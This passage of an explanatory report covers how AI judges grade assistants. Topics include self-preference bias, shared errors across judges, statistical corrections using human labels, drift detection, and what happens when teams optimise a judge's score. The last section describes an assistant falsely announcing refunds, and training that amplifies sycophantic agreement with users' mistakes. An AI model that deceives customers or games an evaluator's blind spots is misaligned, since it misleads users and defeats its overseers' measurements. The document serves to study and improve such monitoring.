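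A simpler explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. For an answer of n tokens, its predictability is the average

(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the request and all earlier tokens)

A log-likelihood near zero means that the judge would have written nearly the same text. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), judges tend to treat this likelihood as quality. Models in the same family write similarly, so this explanation predicts that a judge will favour text from its own family even if it can't recognise the source.

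Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge graded answers from another model in its family and from models in the other three families, but never its own. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which means the judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% and 25% respectively.

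They then estimated how much coming from the judge's own model family raised an answer's chances of winning, controlling for quality, length and other features. When they also controlled for predictability, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. Predictability may therefore account for much of the preference, but the researchers don't treat this as proof that predictability causes it. Something else that models in a family share, such as a standard for what a good answer contains, could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to win.

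### Telling bias from a deserved preference

If a judge prefers answers by its own model, those answers may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two possibilities by subtracting a reference score for true quality:

bias = judge's score for its own answers − reference score for the same answers

An operator that wants to compare two assistants should do this for both, since some judges pass too many replies from every assistant. Suppose the judge passes 88% of replies from version A, which belongs to its own model family, and 80% from version B. Reviewers who read the same replies pass 84% and 82%. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high for A and 2 points too low for B. These errors increase A's lead from 2 points to 8.

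An operator without labels can compare how different judges treat the same answers. In the table, based on figures from Awuni and colleagues, "support" is the share of comparisons that a model family won. A comparison counts as half a win if the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's average support for its rivals |
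|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Llama | 0.54 | 0.51 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Yi | 0.50 | 0.42 | +0.08 | 0.00 |

The last column is a misleading measure of bias because it also depends on how good each family's answers were. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Comparing different judges on the same answers shows that all four favoured their own family, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The average, 6.7 points, is enough to change a ranking, since it was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of models.

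Comparing judges with one another can't rule out that the related judge is right and the other three are wrong, so Awuni and colleagues had two people label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote what. On the pairs where the two people agreed, controlling for their verdict didn't reduce the family effect at all. But they agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

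*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a bigger effect on medical questions, where eight judges ranked eight answers. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This figure combines preference for a judge's own answer with preference for its family's, because one of the two answers came from the judge itself.

Questions with verifiable answers give a clearer test than human opinion, and results on them suggest that much of the preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were more often right. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge itself answered badly. This bias remains a problem for an operator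 whose assistant and judge run on the same model, because the conversations the operator most needs to find are those in which that model did badly.

Some of this harmful preference may also have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges voted on their own answers with how they voted when another model's answer replaced theirs. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Those examples contained 89.6% of the total self-preference measured, however, so the correction removed many weak cases.

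The size and even the direction of the bias vary between judges. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one collection, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Choosing a more capable judge doesn't reliably help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that in a study of 20 models by Yang, Hu and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

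### Model work against human work

Operators also compare their assistants with human staff, for example to decide which conversations the assistant should handle. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge that shares these models' weaknesses may not notice that their work falls short.

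Such a judge could even prefer the model's work to better human work without favouring its own output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project in which Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart crammed with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. A model that considers crowded charts good will draw them, and may well prefer them when asked to judge, no matter who made them.

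A preference for machine-written work can also be correct. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI-written reviews of academic papers were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. One of the judges was an AI model, which might have been biased. But Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. If an AI judge rates a shop's assistant above the shop's human staff, the shop likewise needs people to compare some of the replies without knowing who wrote them.

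### Errors that judge and assistant share

A judge with no self-preference can still miss a failure because it makes the same factual error as the assistant. Adding judges helps only if they miss different failures. Suppose the shop has three judges, and each misses 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same failure 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same 30%, the second and third judges catch nothing that the first missed.

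The middle row of the table assumes that all three judges miss the same 20% of failures, and that each judge independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each judge therefore again misses 30% of failures in total.

| How the misses are related | Failures missed by all three | Failures missed by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 20% of failures invisible to all | 20.2% | 23.4% |
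| Identical | 30% | 30% |

Even with independent judges, a majority vote misses more than a fifth of failures. Most of the benefit comes from investigating any conversation that at least one judge flags, but this also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, at least one of three independent judges will flag 14.3% of them.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on some tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. The overlap was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

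Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models on a panel make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of the 100 people who had labelled each pair served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time.

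Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2. Adding judges can't raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different mistakes. On two other collections of sentence pairs, and on a test of preferences between answers, the nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

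The majority verdict isn't always the only reasonable one. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be readings they share with a minority of people. This matters less for the shop's refunds, where a payment record can settle the question.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models can also share errors with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for grading. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they reasoned at length, and the vendors' more expensive models did no better. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including shared training and conventions that the rubric left unstated, but can't distinguish between them with their data.

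The shop can measure how much its own judges' misses overlap by taking 100 failures that people have confirmed and counting how many all three judges missed. About 3 would suggest that the judges miss failures independently, and about 30 would mean that one judge is enough. Reviewers must find those failures in a random sample of conversations, not among flagged ones.

### A judge from another company, or several judges

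The easiest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different family, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests using one family only for judging. When a team compares assistants built on models from two companies, the judge should come from a third. This removes the advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it doesn't address the preference for markdown that *Judging the Judges* found in models from several companies. It reduces shared errors only partly. The correlation between two judges' errors in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the benefit depends heavily on which second model the team picks. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so some family preference may remain.

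A panel of judges can dilute each member's preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight. A panel of three judges from one company and one from another is therefore a poor choice, especially if the first company also supplied the assistant.

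The evidence that panels are more accurate than single judges is mixed. Kohli summarises a 2024 study in which panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge. In Kohli's own tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine. On one collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, because weaker judges outvoted it. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

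An operator without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel protects it from relying on the worst. Once it has labels, it can choose the best judge and avoid paying for the others. If it still wants a panel, five judges are probably enough, since Kohli's first five supplied about 2.0 of the 2.2 effective votes.

### Rubrics, reference answers and hidden style

Studies disagree about whether a rubric prevents self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges graded answers one at a time against a rubric that described each level of quality. Judges running on the model 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers 0.874 on average and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. The Luna judges therefore scored both sets of answers higher than the Sonnet 5 judges did, by a slightly larger margin for Sonnet 5's. Among the longer answers, additional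 length did not raise scores. But the test covered only one model per family.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers five model families and reports that judges favoured their own outputs and those of models in the same family, even when the criteria were objective. The bias was much worse in pairwise comparisons than in rubric-based grading, which is a reason to prefer rubrics. The medical study suggests that a rubric has limited influence, though. When its judges ranked answers on overall quality without any criteria, their rankings matched their rubric-based verdicts on 91.5% of pairs.

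Reference answers address shared errors more directly, because they supply facts that the judge may lack. A note that American kettles run on a different voltage would let the judge catch the bad advice about plug adapters. But if a model writes the reference and repeats the assistant's error, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct with more confidence than before. The shop should therefore take its references from the policy text, product data or an expert, though they will still cover only the questions that somebody anticipated.

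*Beyond the Surface* identifies writing style and the judge's later stages of training as two factors that influence self-preference and can help reduce it. Formatting is easy to hide, because an ordinary program can strip out headings and bold text before the judge reads a reply. To hide other aspects of style, the shop would need another model to rewrite every reply, which could add or remove a promise. The rewritten replies would also sound like the model that rewrote them, so they could be unusually familiar to a judge from that family.

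Operators should also remove the model's name from the prompt, though this alone isn't enough. *UDA* found that large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when the names were shown, while small models did the opposite. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that labels attributing an answer to the judge or to another model can shift verdicts in either direction.

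Having the judge reason for longer before its verdict has produced mixed results. It reduced harmful self-preference on the questions with verifiable answers, but more reasoning effort made no difference on IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact the judge doesn't have. For the shop's refunds, checking the payment records is the most reliable protection against a shared error, because the records don't depend on any model's judgement.

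## Correcting measured rates with human labels

Payment records can show whether a refund was made, but many of the kettle shop's conversations, such as questions about which kettle to buy, leave no record to check. For those, the shop has only its judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. To estimate how many of these conversations failed, the shop can have people label a sample, called the calibration set, and use the difference between their count and the judge's to correct the judge's overall figure. The corrected figure estimates what the reviewers would have found if they had read every conversation, so it leaves out any faults they tend to overlook.

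### Why the flagged rate is not the failure rate

Suppose the judge reads 10,000 conversations and flags 1,000. Its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.92, so it flags 60% of failed conversations and 8% of sound ones. If θ is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts genuine flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

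θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the shop, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.52, or 3.8%.

| | Failed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 231 | 769 | 1,000 |
| Judge passes | 154 | 8,846 | 9,000 |
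| Total | 385 | 9,615 | 10,000 |

Only 23% of the flags mark real failures. Conversations without a failure outnumber those with one by 25 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

For the same reason, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.91 | 2.0% |
| 0.92 | 3.8% |
| 0.93 | 5.7% |
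| 0.94 | 7.4% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which means the calibration set was too small or no longer matches the log. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Changing sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers the estimate only from 4.8% to 3.2%.

The shop has to estimate specificity from human labels. If people label 200 conversations as sound and the judge passes 184 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.88 to 0.96. That range is compatible with any true failure rate from zero to about 11%.

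*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction for model judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. The paper tests both on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

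Uncorrected rates also understate changes. If the shop's true failure rate fell from 30% to 10%, the flagged rate would fall only from 23.6% to 13.2%. Every measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.52. Luo and Gao use this multiplier, usually written J, to compare judges. The correction formula divides by J, so no correction is possible when J is zero, as it was for Lumivate's gate, which flagged nothing.

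### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which the OpenHands researchers used to combine ratings with predictions, corrects the count without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For the kettle shop, it would work as follows:

1. People label 1,000 conversations drawn at random and find 38 failures, or 3.8%.
2. The judge grades the same 1,000 and flags 98, or 9.8%. It overstates the failure rate in this sample by 6.0 percentage points.
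3. The judge flags 10.0% of the remaining conversations. Subtracting the 6.0 points gives an estimate of 4.0%.

As a formula:

estimate = flagged rate in the rest − (flagged rate in the sample − human failure rate in the sample)

A refined version, known as PPI++, gives the judge a weight w:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + w × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

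With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 it uses only the human labels. The sample had slightly fewer flags than the rest of the log, so it probably also had slightly fewer failures, and w determines how much to adjust for that. When the log is much larger than the sample, the best w is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For this judge it is about 0.21, which gives an estimate of 3.8%.

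The table compares the methods using human labels on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, assuming the judge has read enough conversations that chance hardly affects the share it flags.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | ±1.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±1.1 points |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge and counting the failures that people found. Even with the best weight, adding the judge makes 1,000 human labels only as precise as about 1,125 would be alone. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would make them as precise as about 3,250.

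Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove part of this ranking in general. When the labelled conversations are a large random sample of a large log, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and choosing the best weight lowers it further. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best weight and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. For one of the three pairs, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate with either of the two judges tested.

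Those figures show an advantage for prediction-powered inference over Rogan-Gladen, but not over human labels alone. Each test used between 41 and 49 labels. With that many labels and a win rate near one half, the standard formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide without any judge. Lee and colleagues compared Rogan-Gladen with human labels alone and found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to do better, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The accuracy a judge needs is highest when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 3.8%, it would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.97 each.

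Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the labels come from an earlier period and the failure rate has since changed. Suppose the shop's failure rate rises from 3.8% to 10% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now flags 13.2% of conversations. Subtracting last month's error of about 6 points gives 7%, which is too low because the judge's average error depends on the failure rate. Rogan-Gladen gives 10%. Lee and colleagues compared five methods in simulations where the calibration set and the new data had different success rates, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. The shop can also add extra failures to a Rogan-Gladen calibration set, because the method estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. But if the shop takes those failures from conversations the judge flagged, the sensitivity estimate will be too high, because the judge caught all of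 them.

### Comparing two releases

Operators often care less about the failure rate than about whether a new version of the assistant has changed it. Suppose the shop releases a version that writes longer apologies, and the judge mistakes some of them for admissions of a fault. The judge's specificity falls from 0.92 to 0.889. The true failure rate stays at 3.8% and sensitivity at 0.60, but the share flagged rises from 10% to 13%.

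If the shop corrects both figures with the old calibration set, its estimate for the new version is (0.13 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.52 = 9.6%. The correction enlarges the false increase from 3 points to nearly 6.

More conversations make this mistake look more certain. With 50,000 conversations per version, the difference between 10% and 13% is about 15 times its standard error, so it would be significant under any ordinary test. High agreement between the judge and people doesn't prevent such errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated tests on uncorrected judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one of the paper's examples, a judge had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters but would have led a researcher to publish a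 difference that didn't exist.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when a team reuses one model's calibration set for another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models, as an operator might with an existing version and its replacement.

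On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
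| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration set made the error much worse, and the interval fell far from the true value. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the labels on Qwen's answers gave a wrong estimate of how often the judge accepted Gemma's correct ones. Only prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right, and it still overstated the size threefold.

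Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is whether J is high enough for each model, because a low J magnifies any calibration error. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. The second check is whether J differs between the models. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set.

Both checks would have given a warning in biology. The mathematics questions passed the second check and had moderate values of J, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is sound.

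For an operator with rare failures, the second check has a further weakness. The error from using the old calibration set on a new version is

error = [θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity] / J

At a failure rate of 3.8%, the fall in specificity from 0.92 to 0.889 shifts the shop's estimate by 5.7 points. A change of the same size in sensitivity would shift it by 0.2 points. But J combines the two, and sensitivity is very uncertain when a random sample contains few failures. The shop would need to label about 50,000 conversations per version to detect this change in J, but only about 700 sound conversations per version to detect the change in specificity, so it should compare specificity between versions on its own.

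The safest approach is to label a new random sample from each version. With 1,000 labels per version, the human failure rates alone would show the difference to within about 1.7 points. That is enough to reject the false increase of nearly 6 points, but not to detect an improvement of half a point.

### How much a judge can reduce the need for labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels any such correction can save. For pass/fail verdicts, they first show that no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

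n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when the judge has read enough conversations. Their main theorem is that if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the assistant succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

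The shop's judge meets this condition, because it agrees with the labels on 91% of conversations and the assistant succeeds in 96%. In other words, the judge makes more errors (769 false alarms and 154 misses) than the assistant has failures (385). The following argument shows why this limits its value, for any judge that does better than chance:

1. The judge's errors are its false alarms plus the failures it misses. The assistant's failures are those the judge catches plus those it misses.
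2. If the errors are at least as numerous as the failures, the false alarms must be at least as numerous as the failures it catches. So at most half of its flags are genuine.
3. The squared correlation is the product of two fractions:

ρ² = (genuine share of flags − θ) / (1 − θ) × (sensitivity − flagged rate) / (1 − flagged rate)

4. The first fraction can't exceed the genuine share of flags, which is at most one half. The second can't exceed 1, so ρ² can't exceed one half.

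For the shop's judge, the fractions are 0.20 and 0.56, so ρ² is only 0.11. A judge could approach the limit of 0.5 only if failures were rare and it flagged every one of them, with just one false alarm per failure.

The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct, that people label conversations drawn uniformly at random, and that the judge agrees with those labels at least half the time. It also assumes that the correction uses only the verdicts and labels, not what each conversation was about. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments on exam questions and on MT-Bench, the benefit stayed below a factor of two when the judge graded models of similar or greater ability, and it was often much smaller. The clearest exception was when the strongest models judged Llama 2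 7B, a far weaker model.

The limit is higher if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the assistant, where ε is less than 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, a judge that can look up orders and payments might make errors in 1% of conversations while the assistant fails in 4%. Then ε is 1/4, and each human label could be as useful as up to eight labels without the judge.

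The theorem applies only to estimating a rate. The shop's judge is still useful for finding failures that need fixing, because 23% of the conversations it flags are real failures, compared with 3.8% of all conversations.

Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank two versions correctly. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can overstate one version's success rate by 5 points and understate the other's by 5, so it could rank them in the wrong order unless their true rates differ by more than 10 points.

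### When the judge or the traffic changes

A calibration set measures one judge's error rates at one point in time. Operators usually access the judge through another company's service, and that company may update the model without notice. If the share of flagged conversations then rises, the operator can't tell whether the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these possibilities with a fixed set of human-labelled conversations, called anchors. The judge regrades an anchor at regular intervals while it grades new conversations. Since the anchors and their labels never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

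The shop will want to check this gap every day, but a test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the shop runs the test once. When Li ran a standard test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each regraded anchor that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The shop can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm at $20, because the 5% limit covers all the checks combined. A second process of the same kind tracks the scores on new conversations. If only the second process raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the assistant. If the anchor process also raises one, either earlier or within a set number of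 conversations afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. Its main weakness is that it can't identify two changes at once. If the assistant gets worse in the same week that the judge changes, the method identifies only the judge as the cause.

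When the judge changes, the shop can usually keep its human labels and recalculate the correction by running the new judge on the labelled conversations. It should also run the new judge on a past month's log to compare the old and new figures for the same conversations.

Anchors can't reveal a problem caused by new kinds of conversation. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge can stop agreeing with people when only the traffic or the operator's policies change. Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of false refund announcements but only 30% of invented promises. If failures are split evenly between the two, its sensitivity is 0.60. If invented promises grow to four fifths of all failures, its sensitivity falls to 0.42. A correction that still uses 0.60 would then lower the failure rate from 3.8% to 2.5%, although just as many conversations fail as before. The old anchors would show no change,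 because the judge still grades them the same way.

Only new labels can reveal this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that has people label about 300 items a week. The sample covers each of the judge's possible decisions and includes extra items from the newest part of the catalogue, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. The team accepts more disagreement between the judge and the human raters in weeks when the raters disagree more with one another. During a large online test, the judge stayed within the permitted range every week, but the reviewers found recurring faults that the agreement scores didn't show, including gaps in the rubric.

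For judges that give numerical scores, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds a check that needs no new labels. The check counts how many new scores fall outside the range of scores in the calibration set. If many do, and the labels give little information about how quality changes near the ends of that range, the operator shouldn't report a corrected level.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be and how well the judge predicts them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning. If a study would need n* labels without a judge, then with N judge verdicts it needs n, where

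1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose a study would need n* = 200 labels without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. With 400 judge verdicts it needs about 92 labels, and with 2,000 it needs about 65. Adding more verdicts can't reduce the number below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

Without a judge, the kettle shop would need about 1,420 random labels to estimate its failure rate to within 1 percentage point. It needs about 1,260 with its present judge, and would need about 440 with the better judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The shop may therefore save more labels by giving the judge better records than by choosing a more sophisticated correction.

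The shop must first estimate ρ² from a small pilot sample, and it will collect too few labels if that estimate is too high. Arawjo suggests using a judge to supplement human labels only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and never if it is below 0.2, which rules out the shop's present judge. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction, but that is far too few for rare failures. At a failure rate of 3.8%, a random sample of 15 has a 56% chance of containing no failures.

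When labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the labels support. The resulting estimate varies less from one sample to another, but it is biased if the true error rates lie outside those ranges. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that handled conversations separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were fewest.

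### Which conversations to label

A simple random sample is easy to analyse, but most of the labels go to conversations that both the judge and the reviewers pass. The shop can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates. With 1,000 labels, the best split is about 270 flagged and 730 unflagged conversations.

| | Share of the log | Labelled | Failures found | Failure rate |
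|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 270 | 62 | 23.0% |
| Not flagged | 90% | 730 | 12 | 1.6% |

The shop then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of the log, which gives 0.10 × 23.0% + 0.90 × 1.6% = 3.8%. Dividing 74 failures by 1,000 labels would give 7.4%, almost double the true rate. The margin of error is about ±1.0 point, so these 1,000 labels give the same precision as about 1,470 random ones, compared with 1,125 for a random sample with the best correction. The theorem's limit of two doesn't strictly apply, because the labels no longer come from a uniform random sample.

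The shop can also sample some kinds of conversation more heavily than others. Kim recommends collecting more human labels for the kinds where the judge predicts those labels poorly. In calculations with two groups, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% when the judge was much better at one group than the other, but by little more than 2% when the gap was moderate. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a related method, importance sampling, which is more likely to select the conversations that contribute most to the uncertainty. Whenever the shop samples unevenly, it must record each conversation's chance of selection so that it can weight the results. Conversations that users chose to rate can't replace a designed sample, because nobody knows how likely each user was to leave a rating.

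The Rogan-Gladen correction requires enough human labels of both failures and sound conversations. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each. They then divide the remaining labels using the pilot's rough estimates of the judge's error rates, along with the share of conversations the judge flags. For the shop, most of the remaining labels should go to sound conversations, because most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the estimate of specificity.

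The shop also needs to keep the labels it uses to improve the judge separate from those it uses to measure the judge's errors. If it rewrites the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the calibration set, the judge will look more accurate on those conversations than it is on new ones, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo notes that evaluation tools rarely enforce this separation. The shop can enforce it by setting aside a random half of each month's labels before anyone edits the prompt.

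## What happens when a team optimises the score

A score corrected with human labels describes the assistant as it was when people labelled the sample. If the shop then changes the assistant to raise the score, the correction can stop being valid, because some changes raise the score only by producing more of the replies that the judge rates too highly. The risk depends on how the shop uses the score. It can watch the score to see whether conversations are getting better or worse, use it to choose releases, or train on it, which means repeatedly adjusting the model or its instructions to raise the score.

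### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Suppose the payment system times out in 1% of the kettle shop's refund conversations. In those conversations, the assistant admits the problem 80% of the time and falsely announces a refund 20% of the time. The judge reads only the reply and scores the false announcement higher than the admission. This error affects only 0.2% of refund conversations, so the monthly average score is still good enough for monitoring.

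Suppose the shop has the assistant draft N replies each time and sends the one with the highest score. After a time-out, the shop sends a false announcement whenever the drafts include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ.

| Drafts per reply | False announcements after a time-out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 97% |

With the same judge, the average score has gone up, but false announcements are now almost five times as common. Training has a similar effect, except that it builds the preference into the model.

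Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule. If a share p of replies has some fault before training, light training of strength β changes that share by about

β × p × (1 − p) × (average score with the fault − average score without it)

Light training makes a fault more common if replies with that fault score higher on average than replies without it, but has little effect on a fault that rarely appears in the model's replies. Under heavier training, a few faulty replies with very high scores can be enough to make the fault more common, even if most faulty replies score badly.

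Researchers tested the effect of optimising a score on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. An operator that looked only at the average across all questions could therefore see an improvement while the assistant got worse on about a third of them.

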